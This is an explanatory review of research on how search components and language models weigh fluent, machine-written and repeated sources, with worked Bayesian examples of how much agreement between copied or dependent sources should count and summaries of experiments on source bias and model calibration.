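# How fluent and repeated sources sway language models, and why agreement makes them sound surer

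## How a language model takes in sources, and how its confidence is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their makers train them on a vast stock of text, and many products also search the web or a private collection after a user asks a question, then give the model the results. The answer then depends partly on those documents, and a wrong document can still be well written, close to the topic, or repeated on a dozen sites. This raises two questions. The first is whether models treat polish, relevance and repetition as signs of reliability. The second is whether several documents with the same claim make a model sound surer than it should, since agreement is weak evidence when the sources copied one another. The evidence on repetition is firmer than the evidence on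 fluent style, which is a reason to consider them separately.

### One question on its way through a search system

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software fetches documents for a question and places them in the context, the text a model receives along with the question, before the model answers. In *Tessera*, Hua, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced this process over the full English Wikipedia. One of their questions was who produced the film *Willy Wonka and the Chocolate Factory*.

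Before any question arrives, an extractor reduces each web page to plain text, and another program cuts the text into chunks of 1,024 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. When a question arrives, the search component scores the stored chunks against it, partly by shared keywords and partly by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers that put texts with similar meanings close together. A slower and more exact model, the reranker, then takes fifty of the hundred best candidates and scores them again. The top three chunks enter the context and are the only text from Wikipedia that the answering model receives.

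The Wikipedia page names the producers, Stan Margulies and David L. Wolper, in the fact box beside the article. But the page's code holds the two names as a list inside a table cell, and the extractor dropped the list, so the top-ranked chunk had a blank after "Produced by". The name of the director, Mel Stuart, appeared two lines above, and the model gave that name as its answer.

A language model produces an answer one token at a time. It uses everything in the context to compute a probability for each token that could come next, outputs one, adds it to the text and computes again. The basic system has no separate stage that checks whether a document deserves trust. If a model first writes out reasoning about its sources, the same process produces that reasoning. So a document's origin can affect the answer only through tokens in the context and what the model learned about such tokens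 in training.

To measure how much evidence is lost before it reaches the answering model, Hua and colleagues took 5,883 questions whose cited Wikipedia page supported the answer and searched for the supporting words at every stage. The words reached the model for 59.5% of the questions. Extraction lost 44% of the table captions and 16% of the table cells that held evidence, but only 1% of the fragments from ordinary paragraphs. In a further test on 715 questions, they replaced the third chunk, a few hundred words long, with a stored one that held the complete evidence, and accuracy rose from 49.1% to 78.5%. Using a different chunk from the same page instead changed accuracy by only 2.1 points.

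Hua and colleagues counted missing answers but not missing bylines, and text extraction also removes things a person would use to judge a page, including its layout. In *PIXELRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that even the best extractors discard emphasis and visual arrangement, along with many tables and images. Their own system avoids this by giving the model screenshots. A person can usually tell an advertisement from a court record at a glance, but in extracted text the two may differ only in wording.

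The basic design does not pass along a source's address, date or author, but builders can add them. *ContextNest* (2026) makes the point that tracking authorship and document versions requires a layer that retrieval itself does not supply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that builders track such details and bundle each passage with its source, URL and date. Deployed products keep some of this information. Anthropic's documentation page *Web search tool* lists fields for a search result's URL, its title and the date the site was last updated, but none for author or layout. Newer versions of the tool let the model write code that filters the results before it reads them, so an address presumably reaches the model only if the code passes it on.

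Restoring signs of a passage's origin has had mixed results. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) added the paper's title to every paragraph in the search index, because a paragraph may never mention the paper it comes from. Only the search component used the titles, but it found the right evidence more often, and the answers improved as a result. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) tested metadata in the passages the model reads, and there adding more lowered accuracy on every benchmark. Evidently, giving a model signs of origin does not ensure that it uses them well. Without them, a model can rely only on the wording of the passages, their fit with the question and the overlap between them.

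### What a model brings to the documents

Parametric knowledge is what a model acquires in training, held in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that names Margulies and Wolper when given only the question, without documents, is using parametric knowledge. This knowledge can be so limited that correct answers depend almost entirely on the documents. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was 7.0% without retrieval and 71.6% with retrieval and the better of two text extractors.

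A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between two documents, or between a document and the model's parametric knowledge. If the model answers "Margulies and Wolper" unaided, and the search then returns a fan page which says that Mel Stuart produced the film himself, the page conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge. If the search returns both the fan page and the film's credits, the conflict is within the context, whether or not the model could have answered alone.

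Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. One multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each token in turn, takes the root that matches the number of tokens, and inverts the result:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

If a model gives the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36, the cube root is about 0.71, and the perplexity, which is the reciprocal of that root, is about 1.4. An odder phrase with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 has a product of 0.001 and a perplexity of 10. Predictable text has low perplexity, whether or not it is true, so a falsehood in stock phrases can score low while a true sentence in a clumsy translation scores high. Work on style therefore often uses perplexity as a rough measure of fluency.

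### Three ways to read confidence

The probabilities a model uses to predict the next token are also the most direct measure of its confidence. Its confidence in a one-token answer is that token's probability, and for longer answers it is usually the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, which is the inverse of the perplexity above. By this measure, a model that gives "Mel" a probability of 0.4 is 40% confident at that point.

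The second measure is verbalized confidence, the probability of being correct that a model gives in words or numbers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use a common prompt that asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The model produces this stated probability as a string of predicted tokens, so it need not match the probability the model assigns to the answer.

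Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten samples name Mel Stuart, confidence is 0.7. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines the measure this way. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead finds the majority answer and averages the confidence that the model stated in the samples that gave that answer, so two figures labelled "self-consistency" may not be comparable.

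The three measures of confidence can disagree about a single answer. A model may state 95% confidence in an answer whose tokens had a probability of 0.4 and which appeared in six of ten samples. To find out which figure is best, we have to compare each with the facts.

### Comparing confidence with the facts

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Calibration is usually summarized by expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, commonly into ten bins of equal width, and average the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

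Suppose a model gives ten answers, each at 90% confidence, and six of them are right. All ten fall into one group. Their average confidence is 0.90 and their accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE is 0.30.

The Brier score squares the difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and averages the squares, so lower is better. In the example, six answers contribute 0.01 each and four contribute 0.81 each, which gives an average of 0.33. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Mean confidence on incorrect predictions averages confidence over the wrong answers only.

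The table shows why papers tend to report several of these measures. Each row has the same ten answers, six of them right, but the confidence in those answers differs from row to row.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Mean confidence on incorrect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 for all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 for the six right, 0.10 for the four wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

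A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.60 gets a perfect ECE, but this doesn't help a user tell which answers to doubt. The model in the last row is far more useful, although its ECE is worse.

Mean confidence on incorrect predictions matters most when the concern is bad evidence, because it isolates the harmful case of a confident wrong answer. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, used it to compare a model with and without tools. They averaged only over questions that every version got wrong, so the difference could not come from versions missing different questions. Without tools, their small model's mean confidence in its wrong answers was 0.879 on one standard set of search questions.

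Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four question sets and measured the token probability of each answer, changing only the text that preceded it. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. The AUROC of token confidence rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of verbalized confidence stayed at 0.702, so verbalized confidence did better in the first comparison and worse in the second. The better reading clearly switched in 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set. This may explain much of the earlier dispute about the three readings, because papers read the token score in different places and some do not report where.

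Agreement between samples has an equally mixed record. Kim and Kang cite work by Xiong and colleagues (2024) in which it did better than verbalized confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for two model families, with an AUROC of 0.956 and 0.937 for verbalized confidence against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. Agreement did worse partly because some wrong answers had unanimous support. The test had only 100 questions and fewer than ten errors per model, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Verbalized confidence can also fail completely. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models asked plainly for a percentage give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A claim that a document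 "raised the model's confidence" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the experimenters measured confidence and what prompt they used.

### Repetition and belief in people

Psychologists studied how repetition affects belief long before language models existed. Hasher and colleagues (1977) had people judge the validity of true and false statements, then brought them back two and four weeks later to judge a mixture of old and new ones. *That's just like, your opinion, man* gives "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies" as one of the false items. People judged repeated statements more valid than new ones, whether true or false, a result known as the illusory truth effect. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at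 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for the literature's bias toward positive results. The effect is small but well established. The usual explanation is processing fluency, meaning that people find a familiar statement easier to take in and read that ease as a sign of truth. This is reasonable, since true statements are probably repeated more often than false ones. The evidence is weaker for fluency produced by other means, and *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* notes that experiments which varied the visual contrast of the text gave mixed results.

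Knowing a claim's source does not reliably stop repetition from making the claim seem truer. Begg and colleagues (1992) were among the first to find this effect for statements from untrustworthy sources, and people easily forget where they learned something. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) labelled product claims as advertising or as scientific studies in large white letters on a colored background. The labels made no significant difference to later truth ratings among people who had merely read the claims. Prior knowledge does not reliably protect people either. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found the effect for statements that people knew to be false, and Warren (2019), in *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true*, gives the example of the claim that the leopard is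 the fastest land animal. Judging accuracy at the first encounter did remove the effect in Bell and colleagues' second experiment. A language model that favors a repeated claim produces a similar result, but this does not show that the cause is similar. The explanations for people rely on a feeling of ease and on lapses of memory, whereas repeated words in a model's context enter directly into the calculation of the next token, and repeated words in its training data change its parameters. Low perplexity is the nearest counterpart to fluency, but it is a property of the model's predictions and does not imply that the model feels any ease.

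## How much agreement between sources should count

Five pages that agree may be strong evidence or no evidence at all, depending on how they came to agree. Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence, determines how much the agreement should count in each case. It is therefore the standard for judging how people and language models respond to repetition.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

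new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 should not change how likely we think the claim is.

### Independent sources, copies and partial copies

Suppose a reader gives a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that a new supplement shortens colds. Reviewers test the supplement, and each asserts or denies the claim. A reviewer asserts it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. One assertion therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 9 and the probability to about 31%.

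Suppose five reviewers assert the claim. They are independent if, given whether the claim is true, one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Independent reviewers still tend to agree, because they are all testing the same supplement. If the five are independent, the probability that they all assert the claim is 0.8⁵ when it is true and 0.2⁵ when it is false. Their likelihood ratios multiply to 4⁵ = 1,024, which raises the probability that the claim is true to about 99%.

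If the other four copied the first without testing anything, they would agree with it whether or not it was right. Their pages would add no evidence, so the combined ratio would stay at 4 and the probability at about 31%.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose each later reviewer copies the first with probability 0.5 and otherwise does a test. Once the first has asserted the claim, a later reviewer asserts it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The combined ratio is

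0.8 × 0.9⁴ / (0.2 × 0.6⁴) = 20.25

and the probability is about 69%. Each later page multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 4.

| Pages asserting the claim | All independent | Later pages copy with probability 0.5 | All later pages are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 40% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% | 31% |
| 5 | 99% | 69% | 31% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 94% | 31% |

A denial still counts as full evidence, because a reviewer who copies a page can't contradict that page. A later reviewer who denies the claim must therefore have tested it, so the denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. If one of the four later reviewers denies the claim and the other three assert it, the probability that it is true is about 27%, compared with 69% if all four assert it.

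In the middle column, enough pages eventually justify near-certainty, because each might rest on a fresh test. They can't justify it when every report passes through one source that may be wrong. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for sources that each issue three reports, with each report right 65% of the time. When the correlation between one source's reports was 0.3, a second agreeing report counted 0.53 as much as an independent one, and a third only 0.18. The source itself was right about 75% of the time, so no number of its reports can justify more confidence than the source deserves.

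A similar ceiling applies to numerical estimates. Shao and colleagues cite a result by Clemen and Winkler (1985) that, when errors are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation ρ, *k* sources are equivalent to *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five sources are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and even a million are equivalent to fewer than two.

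### Pages that would exist either way

The maker of the supplement has a reason to post the claim whether or not it is true. The probability of such a page is 1 in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and the reader's probability for the claim stays at 10% however many pages the maker posts. The claim may still be true, but these pages are no evidence for it. Real campaigns of copied pages therefore depend on readers who don't notice that the pages share a publisher, or who know this and still fail to discount them.

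A reader seldom knows for certain that a set of pages comes from a campaign, but even a suspicion should make their agreement count for much less. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the maker planted all five pages and a 50% chance that five independent reviewers wrote them. The probability that all five pages assert the claim is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵ = 0.664 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ = 0.500 if it is false. The ratio is about 1.33, which raises the probability of the claim only to 13%. One page under the same suspicion would have raised it to 14%, slightly more than five pages do, because unanimity is itself a sign of a campaign.

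### What a reader needs to know about the pages

The same five pages can thus justify any probability from 10% to 99%, depending on whether they have a common origin and whether the publisher would have posted the claim even if it were false. Shared wording is often the only visible clue to a common origin.

Copying is common in ordinary news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, sampled 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since the sample left out most of the articles they could have matched. Of 150 linked pairs, 52 came from the same news-agency story, 40 from outlets with the same owner and 22 from syndication. Another 27 were false matches, mostly caused by boilerplate such as login pages. Outlets can copy without intending to deceive, but a reader who counted every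 outlet as an independent source would overestimate how many there were.

Paraphrasing removes the shared wording that would show one source depends on another, but the dependence remains. Metales and colleagues used a detector that compares runs of five words. It linked 92% of reprints trimmed in the way newspapers edit agency copy, but none of the 200 articles reworded by each of three language models. Rewrites tend to keep the names in the original, and a test based on new names separated these rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly. But it recognized only 17% of the derivative stories that occurred naturally in the news. Language models have the same difficulty. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrases of one document persuaded models more than distinct supporting documents did.

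Sources can also be dependent without copying each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models answer a question wrongly, they tend to give the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Two articles written by different models may therefore contain the same mistake even if neither drew on the other. The model reading them may also be prone to that mistake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer they already found plausible. In that case, agreement between the source and what the model learned in training is not independent confirmation either.

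### Why frequency still carries information

Repetition should count for something. When sources are mostly honest and at least some of them check claims themselves, a frequent claim is more likely to be true than a rare one, as the 69% in the worked example shows. A reader who keeps only one report from each source loses the findings in the others.

Shao and colleagues calculated the error from each mistake for two sources with three reports each, using the average squared distance from the correct probability. At a correlation of 0.3, treating all six reports as independent gave an error of 0.0092, while using only the earliest report from each source gave 0.0235. At a correlation of 0.6, treating the reports as independent was worse, with an error of 0.0209 compared with 0.0117. Simple counting is therefore the better of these two crude rules when dependence is mild. It fails badly when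 one origin can produce unlimited reports. In the simulations of *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), forecasts that assumed independence grew rapidly worse as reports from a single origin multiplied.

### How people handle dependent sources

Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to allow for shared information. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested for it among people who knew exactly how their information was produced. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for better estimates. Four computers each produced an independent, unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with one of the others. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could work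 out the other three estimates from A's estimate and the averages.

In one task, the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0. The first group saw these numbers, while the second saw computer A's 12 and then the average of 12 with each of the other numbers, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. The best estimate for both groups was the average of the original numbers, 7.75. Averaging the second set gives 9.88, because computer A then has five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

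The two groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks when the 188 people at normal and tripled stakes were pooled. Enke and Zimmermann scored people from 0, for fully correcting for the shared number, to 1, for not correcting at all. The median for those who saw averages was 0.68, and 0.65 when the stakes were tripled. Most people scored close to 0 or 1. At normal stakes, the mistake cost participants about €2.70, almost half of what they typically earned for accuracy.

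People seem to neglect the overlap between sources because they have trouble noticing it, and more messages make it harder to notice. Everyone had to calculate averages like those in the experiment correctly before starting, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the neglect. It disappeared when there were only two computers and one average. Adding two redundant messages to that version brought it back, raising it by about 0.34 on the scale, although the necessary calculation was the same. Having people alternate between independent and dependent information reduced the neglect by 0.25.

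Psychologists have found a similar error with verbal claims. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which participants were equally confident in a consensus whether or not it was based on independent primary sources. There is no exact correct answer here, as there is for the container, but equal confidence is hard to defend if the primary sources are of similar quality. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, a mock social-media study of 78 American adults and 60 real claims, also found that almost everyone moved toward the consensus, which in some cases rested on shared sources.

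### Whether language models discount dependent sources

Some models can do the calculation almost perfectly when the prompt supplies everything they need. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and stated the prior probability, the reliability of the reports and their exact dependence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three fully dependent reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones, when the correct weight was 1. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave them weights of 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna instead stayed too close to the prior. The two successful models had reasoning switched on and the others did not, so the gap may be due to the setting as much as to the model.

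Prompts outside the laboratory do not state how correlated their sources are. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) described in words who had observed what, and asked models to choose between two conflicting accounts. It first repeated one report, then had another speaker pass on the same observation, and finally gave that speaker a separate observation. The table shows how far, in percentage points, each step moved the models' choices toward the account it supported.

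| Model | Same report repeated | Another speaker, same observation | Separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B responded almost entirely to the new observation, which is close to what Bayes' rule requires. For Claude Opus 4.7, the two steps that added no evidence had as much combined effect as the one that did. GPT-6 Sol made the opposite error and moved away from a report when it was repeated. A good result here may not carry over to other tasks, since Sol barely responded to whether sources were independent in another part of the same benchmark.

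Metales and colleagues tested models on short news reports of 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not rely on knowledge from training. When three outlets carried the same text instead of one, Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the claims, up from 6%, and phi4, another small model, accepted 90%, up from 21%. A note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either model. However, both accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, so they were not simply counting each copy as more evidence.

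Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report and none after three copies with the note. This overcorrected for the copying, because under Bayes' rule the copies should count for as much as the single report. Part of the drop occurred because the model had to choose between true and false. When it could also answer "unsure", it accepted only 11% of the claims after one report and was unsure about all of them after three copies with the note.

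A shared origin is harder to spot in real documents, because two papers from one study can differ in title, date and content. Krishna and colleagues tested this with medical claims, including one that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. They first gave GPT-5.5 the main paper from a clinical trial, then asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial. It answered correctly in all ten attempts. In separate conversations, they gave it the later paper from the same trial and asked it to weigh the evidence. In all five attempts, it marked that paper as independent corroboration. It did the same for two other medical claims. These results show that a model can be able to identify a common origin and still treat the papers as independent when it weighs the evidence. Three claims, each tested five times with the same input, are too few to show how often this happens.

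## Experiments on style: whether polished or machine-written text is favoured

A single document can also sway a model through its wording. Polished wording might help a passage when the search component ranks the candidates, or later, when the model chooses between the passages in its context. Different programs do these two jobs, so a preference in one is weak evidence of the same preference in the other.

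Much of the research uses machine-written text, because a language model can reword a human passage while keeping its meaning, and the result is usually more predictable. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 reword 1,000 passages from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with documents that answer them. The originals had an average perplexity of 36.1, and the two sets of rewrites averaged 24.7 and 19.4. A preference for machine text may therefore be a preference for fluency, but rewriting can also change a passage's vocabulary, length and how directly it answers the question.

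### Source bias in search rankings

Source bias is the tendency of a search component to rank machine-written text above human text with the same meaning. To test for it, experimenters have a language model rewrite the passages in a collection, mix the rewrites with the originals and run ordinary queries. They score each ranking twice, first counting only the human passages as correct results and then only the machine versions. The usual score is NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which gives a correct passage more credit the nearer it is to the top. If only first place counts and each query has one relevant passage, NDCG is the percentage of queries for which that passage ranks first.

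A single figure then compares the two scores:

relative Δ = 100 × (human score − machine score) / average of the two scores

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reports relative Δ, the human-text score minus the machine-text score, as a percentage of their average. A negative value means that machine text ranked higher. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, a search model called ANCE ranked the human passage first for 15.3% of queries and the machine version first for 24.7%. The difference is −9.4 and the average is 20.0, so relative Δ is −47. The paper's printed formula divides by the sum of the two scores, but its tables match division by the average, so the scale runs from −200 to +200.

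Machine text has the advantage in most tests of this kind. Xion and Nejdl report results for four well-known search models on two collections. All eight first-place figures are negative, from −7.1 to −51.8, which indicates an advantage for machine text. Wang, Dai and colleagues (*Perplexity-Trap*, 2025) tested six search models on three collections and scored the top three results. All 18 figures were negative, down to −73.4.

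Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these surveys, testing 13 search models on 14 collections, in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. They subtracted the machine share of the top five places from the human share, giving more weight to the higher places. Five of the models were trained on relevance labels, which mark the passages that answer each training query. All 70 results for these five models favored machine text, 61 of them significantly.

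The other eight models had mixed preferences. SimCSE, which was trained without relevance labels, favored human text on 13 of the 14 collections, while GTE, a general-purpose model, favored machine text on 13. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that search methods that match words instead of vectors also vary in their preferences. Search systems therefore do not favor machine text as a general rule.

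Both versions of a passage have the same meaning, so source bias does not in itself favor falsehood. It matters because only a few passages enter the model's context. If a machine-written page with an error and a correct human-written page are about equally relevant, their ranking may determine which one the model receives.

### Why some search models favor machine text

Wang and colleagues attribute the preference for machine-written text to its low perplexity, meaning that its wording is more predictable to a language model. In one test, they had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, and the retrieval model ANCE gave that text higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on each of three collections. However,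 averages can correlate strongly even when perplexity has little effect on the score of any one passage.

The rewrites might also have differed slightly in meaning, so Wang and colleagues ran a two-stage regression. It predicts a passage's perplexity from whether a person or a machine wrote it, then predicts the relevance score from that prediction. Of the 18 estimated effects, 16 were negative, as expected, and 10 of those were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues call the effect relatively weak, but note that even a slight advantage can change the order of two otherwise equal passages.

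This regression isolates the effect of perplexity only if authorship affects the score solely through perplexity. Authorship has two values, so the estimate is the difference in average score between human and machine text, divided by the difference in average perplexity. The estimate would be the same if the search model scored machine text higher because of some other feature, such as its vocabulary.

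Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why perplexity should matter. These search models start as language models trained to fill in hidden words, and are later trained to score passages against queries. Under simplifying assumptions, each entry in the gradient of one training objective is a positive multiple of the matching entry in the other, so a small change to a passage's vectors that makes its words easier to predict also raises its relevance score. One assumption is that the averaged vectors of a query and a relevant passage point in exactly the same direction, which can be only roughly true of real models. The theory also implies that models that are better at language modeling should be better at search, which held for the models they tested except Contriever.

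If the bias came from language modeling, it should appear before a search model receives any relevance labels. Xion and Nejdl tested this by comparing four models that had learned to search without labels with fine-tuned versions of the same models. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task, in this case on MS MARCO, Microsoft's large collection of real queries with relevant passages marked. All the search models in their list of earlier results had trained on MS MARCO. The table gives relative Δ for first place on SciFact and on NQ320K, a version of Natural Questions.

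| Search model | Collection | Before fine-tuning | After MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 |
| Contriever | NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 |
| E5 | NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever Hybrid TQGen+ | SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 |
| AugTriever Hybrid TQGen+ | NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever Hybrid All | SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 |
| AugTriever Hybrid All | NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 |

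Four of the eight figures favored human text before fine-tuning, and only one did afterwards. Xion and Nejdl conclude that fine-tuning on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings toward machine text, but this overstates their results, because three figures moved the other way. The two AugTriever models also became much worse at search, so their percentages are based on few cases. For example, the −75.9 on SciFact comes from 300 queries, in which machine text ranked first about 20 times and human text 9 times.

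Huang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a larger scale, fine-tuning three models on MS MARCO and testing them on 14 collections. Of the 42 results, 34 moved toward machine text. But training on labelled data does not always have this effect. When Xion and Nejdl fine-tuned their four models on the human passages of NQ320K instead, all four came to favor human text on that dataset. Contriever scored +96.4 after this training, and −49.7 when fine-tuned on machine rewrites of the same passages.

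Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation. To measure perplexity as the search model itself would compute it, they attached a word-predicting layer from BERT, an early language model, to the search model. For each query, they then compared a human passage with its machine version and checked whether the one with lower perplexity also had the higher relevance score. If perplexity and relevance were unrelated, this would happen about 50% of the time. On SciFact, it happened 42.2% of the time for Contriever and 46.1% for the version fine-tuned on MS MARCO, even though the fine-tuned version favored machine text. The attached layer may have measured perplexity poorly, since fine-tuning had changed the model beneath it, but these results are still hard to reconcile with perplexity as the main cause.

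Huang and colleagues trace the bias to the training data, where they suspect that passages marked relevant differ from other passages in surface features unrelated to the query. In MS MARCO, the relevant passages had lower average perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection. Machine rewrites differed from human originals in the same two ways. A search model that learned to reward such features would therefore favor machine text, even if it had trained only on human writing.

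Perplexity alone accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation in relevance scores, with correlations between −0.021 and −0.033 across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for a broader difference in the vectors. They subtracted each human passage's vector from that of its machine version and found that the differences pointed in similar directions across collections. This shared direction overlapped with the direction from non-relevant to relevant passages in MS MARCO. The overlap was greater than random directions would produce, but in a space of 768 dimensions that requires a cosine similarity of only about 0.11, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

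Their best evidence comes from an experiment that changed the training data. A search model learns by comparing the right passage for a query with wrong ones. In one version, the wrong passages were all relevant to some other query, so they had the same surface features as the right ones. The resulting model had an average preference of −0.023, on a scale where −1 means machine text fills all the top five places. When training also included a wrong passage from the wider collection that resembled a right answer, the preference for machine text grew to −0.097. When all the wrong passages were of that second kind, it was −0.109.

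This result supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. The first version was also worse at search, perhaps because its wrong passages were easier to reject, so the choice of passages changed more than surface features. Huang and colleagues call relevance training a plausible contributor to the bias, not its sole cause. Length is a less likely cause. The machine passages were often shorter than the human ones, but the models trained on relevance labels still favored them after the experimenters lengthened them.

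Relevance training is currently a better-supported explanation than perplexity alone, because changing the training data changed the preference while the underlying model stayed the same. Low perplexity could still be one of the features that search models learn to score highly. It is unclear what the other features are, or why only some human-written training sets produce the bias.

### Which passage the model follows

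A model given several passages may have to choose between them. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied this choice with ConflictingQA, a set of contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages on each side. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the pages came from Google searches for each answer. The models received the 512 tokens of each page that best matched the question, as plain text without addresses or dates.

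In each trial, a model received one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no". It had to answer using only that text. A paragraph's win rate is the share of such trials in which the model gave the paragraph's answer. For a paragraph supporting "yes", the formula is

WR(p_yes, q) = average over p in P_no of 1[f(p_yes, p, q) = yes]

Here q is the question, P_no is the set of paragraphs supporting "no", and f is the model's answer. The bracket is 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise. Each pair appeared in both orders, and every paragraph was paired with at least five opposing paragraphs. A paragraph paired with six would have 12 trials, and nine "yes" answers would give it a win rate of 0.75.

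The models were LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna v1.5, WizardLM v1.2, GPT-4 and Claude Instant v1, all from 2023 and since replaced. In every model except GPT-4, a paragraph's similarity to the question was strongly related to its win rate. Readability and vocabulary size were unrelated to win rate in all five. Perplexity had a small effect that varied from model to model, and LLaMA-2 slightly favored more predictable text.

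Wan and colleagues then edited the "yes" paragraphs to see what would change the outcome. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or more information, or rewriting the text in a neutral or technical style, either had no effect or lowered the win rate. Adding a first line that named the question raised the win rate substantially, as did adding more of the question's keywords.

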